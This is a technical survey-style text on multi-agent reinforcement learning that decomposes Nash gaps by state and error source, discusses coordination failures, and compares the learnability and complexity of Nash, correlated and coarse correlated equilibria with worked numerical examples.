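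Computing the gains takes only two best responses, but computing the exploitabilities also requires $V^\star$, which usually means solving the game. This isn't necessary in a symmetric zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, where $V^\star$ is zero. It also isn't necessary when comparing two policies for the same player, because $V^\star$ cancels and we can just compare the values the policies guarantee.

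The split does not carry over to games with arbitrary rewards, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, which leaves no single value to measure from. It may even be impossible to say whose policy is at fault. In the earlier game, two players earn 2 each for matching on A or on B. If one always plays A and the other always plays B, each earns 0 and could gain 2 by switching alone. If both switch, they mismatch again and both gains remain, but if only one switches, both gains vanish, whichever player it is.

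### Gains state by state

An agent's gain also splits by state and step, which helps to find where a policy goes wrong. The split uses the averaged advantage of an action. This is what agent $i$ gains by taking action $a_i$ once, in state $s$ at step $h$, and then returning to its old policy, while the other agents act as usual:

$$\bar A_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}) + \sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big] - V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s).$$

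Suppose that agent $i$ switches to another policy $\pi_i'$ and everyone else keeps a Markov policy. Consider one episode of the new play, but value each state as the old joint policy would. The changes in value from one state to the next add up to $-V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1)$, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after step $H$ is zero. Adding the rewards to both sides gives

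$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{i,h} - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[r_{i,h} + V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s_{h+1}) - V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s_h)\Big].$$

Now average over episodes of the new play. The left side becomes the value of the deviation minus the value of the old joint policy. On the right, the average of each bracket, for a given state and a given action of agent $i$, is exactly the averaged advantage. Write $d'_h(s)$ for the probability that the new play is in state $s$ at step $h$. Then

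$$V_{i,1}^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s} d'_h(s)\sum_{a_i}\pi'_{i,h}(a_i\mid s)\,\bar A_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,a_i).$$

If $\pi_i'$ is a best response, the left side is the deviation gain $g_i$, so the gain is the sum of the agent's averaged advantages over the states it would visit by deviating.

This is the performance difference lemma for one agent. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved the single-agent original by the same cancellation, and *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) contains a version for one agent among many. The discounted form multiplies the average advantage over visited states by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, an average advantage of 0.001 gives a gain of 0.1.

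In the stop-or-go example, player 1's best response is to go and then play heads. In the first state, its policy is worth 0.61 and going is worth 0.62, an advantage of 0.01. In the guessing state, its policy is worth 0.62 and heads is worth 0.80, an advantage of 0.18. Player 1 reaches both states with certainty when it deviates, so its gain is $0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19$. Player 2 can gain only in the guessing state, where its policy is worth 0.38 and tails is worth 0.70, an advantage of 0.32. Player 1 goes only half the time under its original policy, so player 2's gain is $0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.16$.

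**Which states count.** The weights $d'_h(s)$ depend on how often the deviation visits each state, but data recorded under the current policy reflect that policy's visits. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. If we weight player 1's advantages by the current policy's visits, we get $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.10$, about half of the true gain. The error grows as the current policy visits the important state less often. If player 1 went there only once in 100 episodes, its true gain would be 0.1998, but this calculation would give 0.0216.

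Kakade and Langford bound the damage using the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy and the current one visit a state. The same argument covers an agent's best response in a finite game when the joint policy is a product policy. The agent's gain is at most this ratio times the sum of the best advantage in each state, weighted by how often the current policy visits that state. When player 1 goes half the time, the ratio is 2 and the bound is 0.20, close to the true 0.19. When player 1 goes once in 100 episodes, the ratio is 100 and the bound is 2.16, which is useless because no player can earn more than 1.

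Gradient training has the same weakness. As Alatur and colleagues note, the gradient of an agent's value with respect to its action probabilities in a state is proportional to how often the current joint policy visits that state. An agent that rarely reaches a state therefore learns very slowly there, even if it could gain a lot. Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a chain of 50 states in which two of three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that chooses at random takes about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until then it sees no reward, so all its estimated advantages are zero. To avoid this, the two propose starting episodes from a more even spread of states.

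**Negative contributions.** A best response sometimes includes an action with a negative advantage in one state because it leads to a state where the player can gain more. If player 1 plays heads with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7, and everything else stays the same, the guessing state is worth only $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ to player 1, whose overall value is 0.46. Going therefore has an advantage of $0.32 - 0.46 = -0.14$. The best response still goes, because player 1 can then play heads and earn 0.80. The total gain of 0.34 is the sum of −0.14 in the first state and 0.48 in the guessing state.

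If player 1 checked only whether a single change of action helps in the first state, it would stop more often, which raises its value a little but leads away from the best response. Sun and colleagues bound the Nash gap using the largest advantage in each state that the best response visits, summed over agents. This bound is convenient in proofs but can be loose. For player 1 alone it is $0.14 + 0.48 = 0.62$, almost twice the true gain.

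The lemma holds for any two policies, so we can swap their roles, which divides the same gain differently. We then follow the current policy and measure how much each of its choices loses compared with the best response's choice, assuming best-response play from then on. In the original example, the best-response value is 0.80 in both states. Player 1 stops half the time and loses $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$ each time, or 0.10 on average. It reaches the guessing state the other half of the time and plays tails there with probability 0.3, which loses $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$. That adds $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.09$.

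| Player 1's gain | First state | Guessing state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages along the best response | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Costs along the current policy | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Nearly all of the gap is in the guessing state when measured by advantages, but slightly more than half is in the decision to stop when measured by costs. Both splits are correct because each of player 1's two changes is worth more when player 1 also makes the other. Costs are often easier to interpret when looking for faults, because they are never negative and concern states that the policy actually visits. However, they require best-response values, which depend on play that the current policy may never have tried.

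Either breakdown holds only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. If player 2 switches to flipping a fair coin, player 1's advantage from heads disappears and its best response is then to stop. During training, every update by one agent changes the single-agent problem that the others face. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) handles this with a companion lemma that compares the values of one policy in two such problems with different rewards and transitions.

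**Correlated policies.** *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the lemma for joint policies with a shared signal at each state. Under a product policy, an agent can change its behaviour in one state and lose nothing in the others, but under a correlated policy, an agent that makes a coarse deviation gives up the signal in every state. A negative advantage in one state can therefore offset a positive advantage in another.

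Consider a game that starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, where a player earns 1 for matching the other's choice of heads or tails. In the first room, both players follow a shared coin and always match. In the second, the other player always plays heads and our player plays heads with probability 0.6, so it earns 0.8 on average across the two rooms. If it ignored the coin, it would match half the time in the first room and could always match in the second, for an average of 0.75. The deviation gain is −0.05, so the player satisfies the CCE condition, even though it could earn 0.4 more in the second room by always playing heads. Farina and colleagues encounter this kind of cancellation in a hardness proof that requires the equilibrium conditions only on average over starting states. They prevent it by adding a small reward for mismatching to the other player's payoff, so that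 gains from correlation can no longer offset bad play in other states.

### Errors from the solver and errors from the data

A learner that does not know the game usually estimates it from data and then solves the estimate. The resulting policy may have a gap because the solver stopped early or because the estimate is wrong, and these problems need different remedies. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, separate them as part of the analysis of a method that learns from a fixed dataset. Write $\hat\pi$ for the learned policy and put a hat on values computed in the estimated game. Let $\dagger$ mark agent $i$'s best response to $\hat\pi_{-i}$. Then

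$$g_i(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\big(\hat V_i^{\dagger} - \hat V_i^{\hat\pi}\big)}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{\big(V_i^{\dagger} - \hat V_i^{\dagger}\big)}_{\text{best-response error}} + \underbrace{\big(\hat V_i^{\hat\pi} - V_i^{\hat\pi}\big)}_{\text{on-policy error}}.$$

The proof adds and subtracts the two estimated values. Chen and Zhang state the identity for one-step games and leave games with several steps to future work, but it does not depend on the number of steps. In longer games, the harder part is bounding the two estimation errors, because mistakes about early transitions affect everything after them.

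The optimisation error is the agent's deviation gain within the estimated game. The learner can compute it without new data and reduce it with more computation. The on-policy error is the amount by which the estimated game overvalues the learned policy. The learner can detect it by playing the policy repeatedly and averaging the rewards. The best-response error is the amount by which the estimated game undervalues the best deviation. Reducing it requires data on what happens when only one agent deviates from the joint policy.

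For the original stop-or-go policy, suppose the learner estimates player 1's payoff for matching on heads as 0.9 instead of 1 and gets everything else right. In the estimated game, player 1's policy is worth 0.582 and its best response is worth 0.72. The optimisation error is 0.138, the best-response error is $0.80 - 0.72 = 0.08$, and the on-policy error is $0.582 - 0.61 = -0.028$. The three errors sum to player 1's true gap of 0.19. A learner that measured the gap in its estimated game would report 0.138.

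A learner can solve its estimated game exactly and still have a Nash gap. Suppose the estimate for matching on heads is 0.5. In the estimated guessing state, both players play heads with probability 2/3 and the state is worth 1/3 to player 1, so player 1 always stops and earns 0.6. In the real game it could go and play heads, which would earn 2/3, so its gain is $2/3 - 0.6 \approx 0.067$. The optimisation error is zero. The on-policy error is also zero, because the learned policy earns 0.6 in both games. The whole gap is best-response error in a state that the learned policy never enters, so no number of test games with this policy would reveal it.

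If the estimated values of the joint policy and of every unilateral deviation are all accurate to within $\xi$, the gain from deviating is at most the optimisation error plus $2\xi$. Usually no tighter bound is available. The $2\xi$ term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples.

Chen and Zhang identify a case where the two estimation errors largely cancel. In their games, each player is penalized for departing from a fixed reference policy, so its best response is unique and changes only gradually as the payoffs change. At the exact equilibrium of the estimated game, each player's policy is its best response in that game. An overestimate of the rewards under the learned policy then raises the on-policy error and lowers the best-response error by the same amount, up to terms of the size of the squared estimation error. The gap shrinks like $1/n$, so halving it takes twice the data instead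 of four times as much.

The cancellation needs a product policy. If the agents share a signal, the on-policy error averages the mistakes over the agents' joint choices, while the best-response error averages them over choices in which the deviating agent acts independently. These averages differ, so the rate goes back to $1/\sqrt n$. The cancellation also needs the penalty. In the stop-or-go game without it, a small change in estimated payoffs can make the best response jump from stopping to going, and the on-policy error was zero, so it could not offset the best-response error of 0.067. The guarantee applies to the gap in the penalised game, which differs from the gap in the original rewards.

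### Changes that agents make together

Every split so far divides gains that one agent can get by changing its policy alone. If a better outcome requires two agents to change their policies at once, it adds nothing to the gap, so it doesn't appear in any split.

Suppose two agents share a reward of 1 if both play A, 2 if both play B, and 0 if they mismatch. If both play A, either agent would lose 1 by switching alone, so the Nash gap is zero, although the agents earn half of what they could. Sun and colleagues point out that games with a shared reward commonly have several such Nash equilibria.

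The loss can be much larger. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game with an even number of agents $n$, each choosing 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. They show that if all agents must follow the same policy, the best expected reward is $2/2^n$, achieved by tossing fair coins. These coin tosses are also a Nash equilibrium, since an agent's own choice doesn't change the expected reward while all the others choose at random. With ten agents, the team earns about 0.002 on average out of a possible 1, even though the Nash gap is zero.

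When rewards differ between agents, the worse outcome can have the smaller gap. In one prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Mutual cooperation has a Nash gap of 2, while mutual defection has a gap of 0. Judging how well the agents do therefore requires looking at their values as well as the gap.

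**The interaction term.** The part that unilateral gains miss has an exact form. If agent 1 changes from $x$ to $x'$ and agent 2 from $y$ to $y'$, the total change in a shared value is

$$V^{x',y'} - V^{x,y} = \big(V^{x',y} - V^{x,y}\big) + \big(V^{x,y'} - V^{x,y}\big) + \big(V^{x,y} - V^{x',y} - V^{x,y'} + V^{x',y'}\big).$$

The last bracket is the interaction between the two changes. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) analyses it to measure the joint improvement when several players update at once. In the A-or-B game, moving either agent alone from A to B lowers the reward by 1, but the interaction adds 3, so moving both changes the reward by $-1 - 1 + 3 = 1$.

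*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) proves that in discounted games the interaction is second order in the policy changes, so halving two small changes cuts it to about a quarter. If both agents in the A-or-B game move a probability $p$ from A to B, the reward is $1 - 2p + 3p^2$. It falls from 1 to 0.83 at $p = 0.1$ and does not get back to 1 until $p = 2/3$. Agents that improve by small steps will never cross this dip, even if they coordinate their steps.

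The interaction can also be negative, so that two changes that help separately do harm together. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with two agents who draw numbers from normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −0.25 and 0.25. The reward is the product of the two numbers, so its average is the product of the centres, −0.0625. If each agent may move its centre by at most 1, agent 1 alone would move up to 0.75 and agent 2 alone would move down to −0.75. Either move by itself would raise the average to 0.1875, but both together would lower it to $0.75 \times (-0.75) = -0.5625$.

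**Dividing a joint improvement.** Kuba and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agents update one after another, each taking into account what the earlier ones have done. Their advantage decomposition holds in any game with a shared reward. For a state $s$ and joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_m)$,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,\mathbf a) - V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s, a_1,\dots,a_j) - Q^{\pi}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})\,\big].$$

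Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a_1,\dots,a_j)$ is the expected total reward if the first $j$ agents take these actions in state $s$, the remaining agents follow $\pi$, and everyone follows $\pi$ afterwards. For $j = 0$ it is $V^{\pi}(s)$. The intermediate $Q^{\pi}$ values cancel in the sum, so these terms, unlike the deviation gains, add up to the whole joint advantage.

In the example with two numbers, agent 1 moves first, from −0.25 to 0.75, and raises the average reward by 0.25. Agent 2 now faces a positive centre, so it moves up to 1.25 instead of down. This raises the reward by another 0.75, to 0.9375. The credit each agent gets depends on the order of updates. If agent 2 had gone first, it would have received 0.25 and agent 1 would have received 0.75.

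Their algorithm turns this into a training procedure. In each round it draws a random order, and each agent in turn maximises its own term minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. The penalty is needed because the terms are averaged over the states the old joint policy visits, and the new one will visit others (Kakade and Langford's measure mismatch). An agent can always get a penalised value of zero by keeping its old policy, so the team's reward never falls from one round to the next. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) builds on the same bound, which gets tighter as the old and new joint policies get closer.

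The sequential procedure still does not escape a poor equilibrium. In the A-or-B game, the full move from A to B splits into −1 for the agent that goes first and 2 for the one that follows. The first agent stays at A because its term is negative, and the second then has no reason to move. Kuba and colleagues prove that the policies their algorithm converges to are Nash equilibria, but do not claim that these are the best ones.

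Finding such missed improvements requires a separate check that lets groups of agents deviate together. When all agents share one reward, we can treat the team as a single agent that chooses the joint action, solve the resulting MDP, and compare its optimal value with the team's current value. In the A-or-B game, this gives a shortfall of 1 even though the Nash gap is zero. Solving the MDP requires maximizing over all $\prod_i A_i$ joint actions in every state. When the rewards differ, each group has to be checked separately using its own members' rewards, and ten agents form 1,023 possible groups.

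## Which kind of equilibrium can be learned

To learn a joint policy with a small gap, one must choose which kind of equilibrium to aim for before collecting data. A Nash equilibrium is the easiest to use, because each agent can carry out its own part alone. But when the agents' rewards differ, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one efficiently, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria (CE and CCE) are far easier to find, but the agents need a common signal to play them.

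### Why Nash equilibria are hard to compute

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the question is how long it takes to find one. Computer scientists study this question using a class of search problems called PPAD, whose standard example is End-of-Line. This problem concerns a huge network of one-way links in which every node has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. We start at one end of a path and must find another end, which exists because a finite path has two ends. We have only a short program that returns the neighbours of any node we name. If the names are $n$ bits long, the network can have $2^n$ nodes, and following the links one by one can take exponentially long.

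Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in one-step games with two players, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem or proved that none exists. General Markov games are at least as hard, since a one-step game is a Markov game with a single state. More data does not remove this difficulty because, as Chen and colleagues note, a learner that has estimated a general-sum game still has to solve the estimate, which is intractable for Nash equilibria.

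Finding a Nash equilibrium remains hard even when a small gap is accepted. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant $\varepsilon$, finding an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps when two players have $n$ actions each. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that the End-of-Line problem takes nearly exponential time. The original exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem, and 2026 preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude report refutations of it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, note that the reported results do not directly contradict the PPAD version, which already allows for savings in running time of that size.

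Polynomial-time algorithms can reach larger gaps when there are few players. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best ones that Deng and colleagues list guarantee a gap of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. The guarantees approach 1, the largest possible gap, as the number of players grows. Deng and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable under the PPAD hypothesis, because for every $\varepsilon$ below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm always reaches a gap of at most $\varepsilon$.

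These results all concern the hardest games of a given size. A learner may still find a good policy in a particular game, and can confirm it by computing the gap, but nobody can guarantee in advance that it will find one.

### How much data a Nash equilibrium can take

The data requirement is a separate obstacle, and it affects different games. With two players and 1,000 actions each, a million observations are enough to see every payoff of a one-step game, and only the computation is hard. With 30 players and two actions each, that would take more than a billion observations, one for each joint action.

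Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, counted payoff queries, in which a learner names a joint action and receives the payoffs. They proved that for some constant $\varepsilon$, any algorithm that finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of an $n$-player game with two actions per player needs $2^{\Omega(n/\log n)}$ queries in the worst case, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". Querying every joint action takes $2^n$ queries, so an algorithm can reduce the exponent by at most a factor of order $\log n$. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) gave an exponential bound for well-supported equilibria, a stricter target in which every action a player uses must be nearly optimal. Rubinstein (2016) gave an exponential bound for a looser target, which lets a fixed fraction of the players gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching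 strategy.

Unlike the results on computing time, these bounds do not depend on any unproved hypothesis. They count only queries, so they hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power and noiseless answers. They assume that the learner knows nothing about the structure of the payoffs and that $\varepsilon$ is below some constant. Song and colleagues note that the bound carries over to Markov games, because one-step games are a special case.

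Checking a candidate policy takes far less data than the exponential number of queries needed to find one. Suppose each of the 30 players has a fixed policy and randomises independently. To estimate what one player earns from one action, we draw the other players' actions from their policies and average the payoffs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,900 queries for each of the 60 combinations of player and action, or 113,000 in all, are enough to measure every player's gain to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

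### What changes when agents share a signal

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) defines a Nash equilibrium as a CCE that is also a product policy. Both targets therefore use the same gap formula and differ only in whether the agents must randomise independently. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum of the agents' best gains from deviating as the formula for Nash equilibria, CEs and CCEs, and changes only which joint policies and deviations are allowed. Every agent may also choose not to deviate, so its best gain is never negative.

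Dropping the independence requirement makes the problem much easier. Let $\mu(\mathbf a)$ be the probability of joint action $\mathbf a$ in a one-step game with payoffs $u_i$. Then $\mu$ is a CCE if, for every agent $i$ and every action $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{\mathbf a} \mu(\mathbf a)\,\big[u_i(a_i',\mathbf a_{-i}) - u_i(\mathbf a)\big] \le 0.$$

The probabilities $\mu(\mathbf a)$ appear only to the first power, so these conditions form a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy $\mu(\mathbf a) = \prod_i x_i(a_i)$, where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s policy. Substituting this product multiplies the unknowns together, so the problem is no longer linear.

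The same inequalities explain why agents can reach a CCE by learning. Suppose agents play a one-step game repeatedly and each adjusts its play until its average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of what the best fixed action would have earned. The frequencies of their joint actions then satisfy the CCE conditions up to $\varepsilon$. A CE also requires each agent to do nearly as well as if it had replaced every use of any one action with another. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that people often say simple no-regret learning reaches a CE when it reaches only a CCE.

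The game of chicken shows what happens if agents learn a CCE and then play without the signal. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A signal tells both drivers to yield with probability 1/2, only the first to dare with probability 1/4, and only the second to dare with probability 1/4. Drivers who follow the signal each earn $0.5 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 7 + 0.25 \times 2 = 5.25$ on average. A driver who ignores it faces an opponent who yields three quarters of the time, so always daring earns $0.75 \times 7 = 5.25$ and always yielding earns $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 2 = 5$. Neither beats following the signal, so the gap is 0.

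Now remove the signal and let each driver yield with probability 3/4 independently. These probabilities are the marginals of the correlated policy. Both drivers now dare at the same time once in 16 rounds, which the signal never allowed, and each earns

$$\tfrac{9}{16}\times 6 + \tfrac{3}{16}\times 7 + \tfrac{3}{16}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 0 = 5.0625.$$

Always daring still earns 5.25, so the Nash gap is 0.1875.

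In any two-player game, the best-response value is the same with or without the signal, because a player who ignores the signal faces only the other player's marginal distribution. Dropping the signal therefore raises a player's gain from deviating by exactly as much as it lowers that player's payoff. The loss can be larger than in chicken. In the earlier three-action game, where a shared die picks (A, A), (B, B) or (C, C), following the die beats any fixed action by 1/3. If each player rolls a private die instead, they earn 7/9 on average, while always playing A would earn 4/3, so the Nash gap is 5/9.

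The signal also raises the drivers' total payoff. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, for payoffs of 7 and 2. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3 on average. The total is at most 9.33 in any of these, compared with 10.5 under the signal. A CCE is a good target if the agents will still have a common signal when they are deployed. Otherwise, the gap that matters is that of the marginals.

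### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, players can learn a CCE and then discard the signal at little cost. Let $\pi$ be an $\varepsilon$-CCE with marginals $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $V$ be player 1's value from the starting state. Neither player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by ignoring the signal, so

$$V^{\dagger,\pi_2} - V^{\pi} \le \varepsilon, \qquad V^{\pi} - V^{\pi_1,\dagger} \le \varepsilon.$$

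Adding the two inequalities cancels $V^\pi$, the only term that depends on the correlation:

$$V^{\dagger,\pi_2} - V^{\pi_1,\dagger} \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the duality gap of the product policy $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, which the players carry out using private, independent copies of the signal. The best-response values stay the same because a deviating player never looked at the other's signal. The argument therefore covers history-dependent as well as Markov policies.

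The duality gap bounds the Nash gap, so each player can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by deviating when the players randomise independently with the same marginals. The following example reaches this bound. Suppose player 1 earns 1 if two coins match and 0 if they do not, and player 2 earns the opposite. A signal picks (heads, heads) with probability 0.325, (heads, tails) with 0.175, (tails, heads) with 0.275 and (tails, tails) with 0.225. Player 1 earns 0.55 and could earn 0.6 by always playing heads, because player 2 plays heads 60% of the time. Player 2 earns 0.45 and could earn 0.5, so each player can gain $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If the players instead randomise independently, player 1 earns 0.5 and its possible gain rises to $0.1 = 2\varepsilon$, while player 2's falls to zero.

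The cancellation fails in general-sum games because the players' total payoff depends on how they coordinate. It also fails in three-player zero-sum games. For example, we can add to chicken a third player who has only one action and whose payoff is the negative of the drivers' total. The payoffs then sum to zero, but the marginals of the drivers' signal still have a gap of 0.1875. Some special classes of multi-player games keep the two-player property.

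### Stationary policies and independent learners

In a Markov game with a last step, backward induction also finds a CCE. At the last step, every state is a one-step game, and a linear program finds a CCE for it. The values of these equilibria become part of the payoffs one step earlier, and the procedure repeats back to the first step. This produces a Markov policy with a separate rule for each step.

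Discounted games have no last step, so researchers often look for a stationary policy, which uses the same rule every time the agents return to a state. The rule in each state depends on the values of later states, which may lead back to that state. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, a constant discount factor and a constant error. When players take turns, only one player's action matters in each state, so correlating their actions makes no difference and a CCE is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium.

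This result requires the equilibrium condition to hold at every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over starting states, the proof also relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which is roughly that satisfying even most of the constraints of a PPAD-hard circuit problem is hard. A 2026 OpenAI preprint reports a proof of the conjecture.

The problem is also hard in games where players do not take turns. Farina and colleagues studied games with a single controller, where both players affect the rewards but only one affects which state comes next. They proved that finding a stationary Markov CCE in these games is PPAD-complete with two players and two actions each, even though a CCE need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium. If a common seed, drawn once at the start, instead picks a stationary policy for each player, no-regret learning finds a CCE of this kind efficiently. The seed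 links the players' choices across states and across repeated visits to the same state, which a stationary Markov rule cannot do.

Daskalakis and colleagues also describe how to avoid the hardness by letting the rule change from step to step. They cut the game off after $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which changes the values by at most about $\varepsilon$ on the scale of a single step's reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the cutoff is 461 steps, so the agents must keep track of the time and store 461 rules for each state instead of one.

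Efficient methods for general-sum Markov games usually rely on coordination. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, studied what agents can achieve when each learns only from its own feedback, without communication or shared randomness. After $T$ episodes, the record of play is a mixture of $T$ product policies. A polynomial-time learner can produce only polynomially many of these, so it would have to find a CCE that is a short mixture of product policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues proved that, under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm finds one at every inverse-polynomial accuracy, for any fixed discount factor. Foster, Golowich and Kakade had proved a related hardness result in 2023 for games with a fixed number of steps. V-learning avoids these limits because agents playing its final policy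 draw a common index from the stored learning history.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also give an algorithm for fully independent agents. If each agent learns the exact long-run value of its actions after every episode, the error after $T$ episodes shrinks like $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With $H = 10$, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ bounds. The paper describes the complexity for discounted games as quasi-polynomial, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential.

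### Recommendations that agents see in advance

A CE must withstand agents who deviate in response to their recommendations, so it matters when agents see those recommendations. Under the definition from the first section, agents see each recommendation as play reaches it, and algorithms can learn such equilibria with polynomial data even for many players. A normal-form correlated equilibrium must withstand more deviations, because a mediator draws a complete policy for every agent before play and shows each agent all of its own policy. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, give the example of a traffic coordinator who sends autonomous vehicles full routing policies before they leave.

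A player who sees the whole policy in advance can sometimes gain by deviating from an equilibrium that backward induction finds. In an example from the paper, player 1 can stop and earn 1.25, or continue to a game where both players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If they both choose Bach, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If they both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, both earn nothing. Using a shared coin flip to pick Bach or Stravinsky for both players is a CE of the second stage. It gives player 1 an average of 1.5, so under backward induction player 1 continues. But if player 1 can see in advance that the coin has landed on Stravinsky, it can stop and earn 1.25 instead of 1, which raises its average payoff to 1.625.

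Anagnostides and colleagues fix this by computing a constant-expectation CE in each state, in which each agent expects the same payoff from obeying any recommendation it gets. An agent that sees its recommendation early therefore learns nothing about how good that state will be. Their algorithm tries every combination of the agents' expected payoffs on a fine grid, solves a linear program for each, and draws the recommendations independently across states. With $n$ agents and at most $A$ actions each, it takes time $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, which is polynomial for a fixed number of agents. For a total payoff between 0 and 1, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it solves up to about 10,000 linear programs per state with two agents and $10^{10}$ with five. The algorithm also needs the complete model of the game.

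The same paper contains a matching hardness result. If the recommendations are independent across states, finding a normal-form CE is PPAD-hard even in games with two steps. This holds with many players who have two actions each and an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of players, and with three players if the error has to be exponentially small. It is not known whether linking the recommendations across states would help.

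Correlated equilibria are also hard to find in other games where each player has a very large or infinite set of strategies. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step games in which two players each choose a point in a $d$-dimensional cube. Player 1 earns more the closer its point $x$ is to player 2's point $y$, and player 2 earns more the closer $y$ is to $f(x)$, for some function $f$. In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, $x = y = f(x)$, so $x$ is a fixed point of $f$. A correlated equilibrium gives something weaker, a finite set of points each of which is an average of values of $f$ on that set. The paper proves that finding such a set is still PPAD-hard when its size is at most polynomial in $d$ and the error is inverse-polynomial, and that it takes exponentially many payoff queries even with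 unlimited computing power.

*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a normal-form CE is in PPAD for game trees with hidden information, such as poker. The problem is PPAD-hard, even with two players, if the number of strategy combinations the equilibrium mixes must be at most quadratic in the size of the game. The paper's algorithm produces equilibria within this limit.

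### Matching the target to the game

The table lists the strongest type of equilibrium with a general learning guarantee for each kind of game. In a Markov potential game, a single function tracks how any agent's value changes when only that agent changes its policy.

| Game | Achievable target | Cost | Needed during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | Nash equilibrium | Polynomial data and time | Private randomness |
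| Markov potential game, many agents | Nash equilibrium | Data grow with the sum of the action counts | Private randomness |
| General-sum, few agents | CE or CCE; a small Nash gap only by search and checking | Data are affordable, but computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard | Common signal for a CE or CCE |
| General-sum, many agents | CE or CCE, with recommendations revealed step by step | Data grow with the largest action count for a CCE, and with its square for a CE | Common signal |
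| General-sum, few agents who see their whole policy in advance | Normal-form CE | Known model; time exponential in the number of agents | Complete policies from a mediator |
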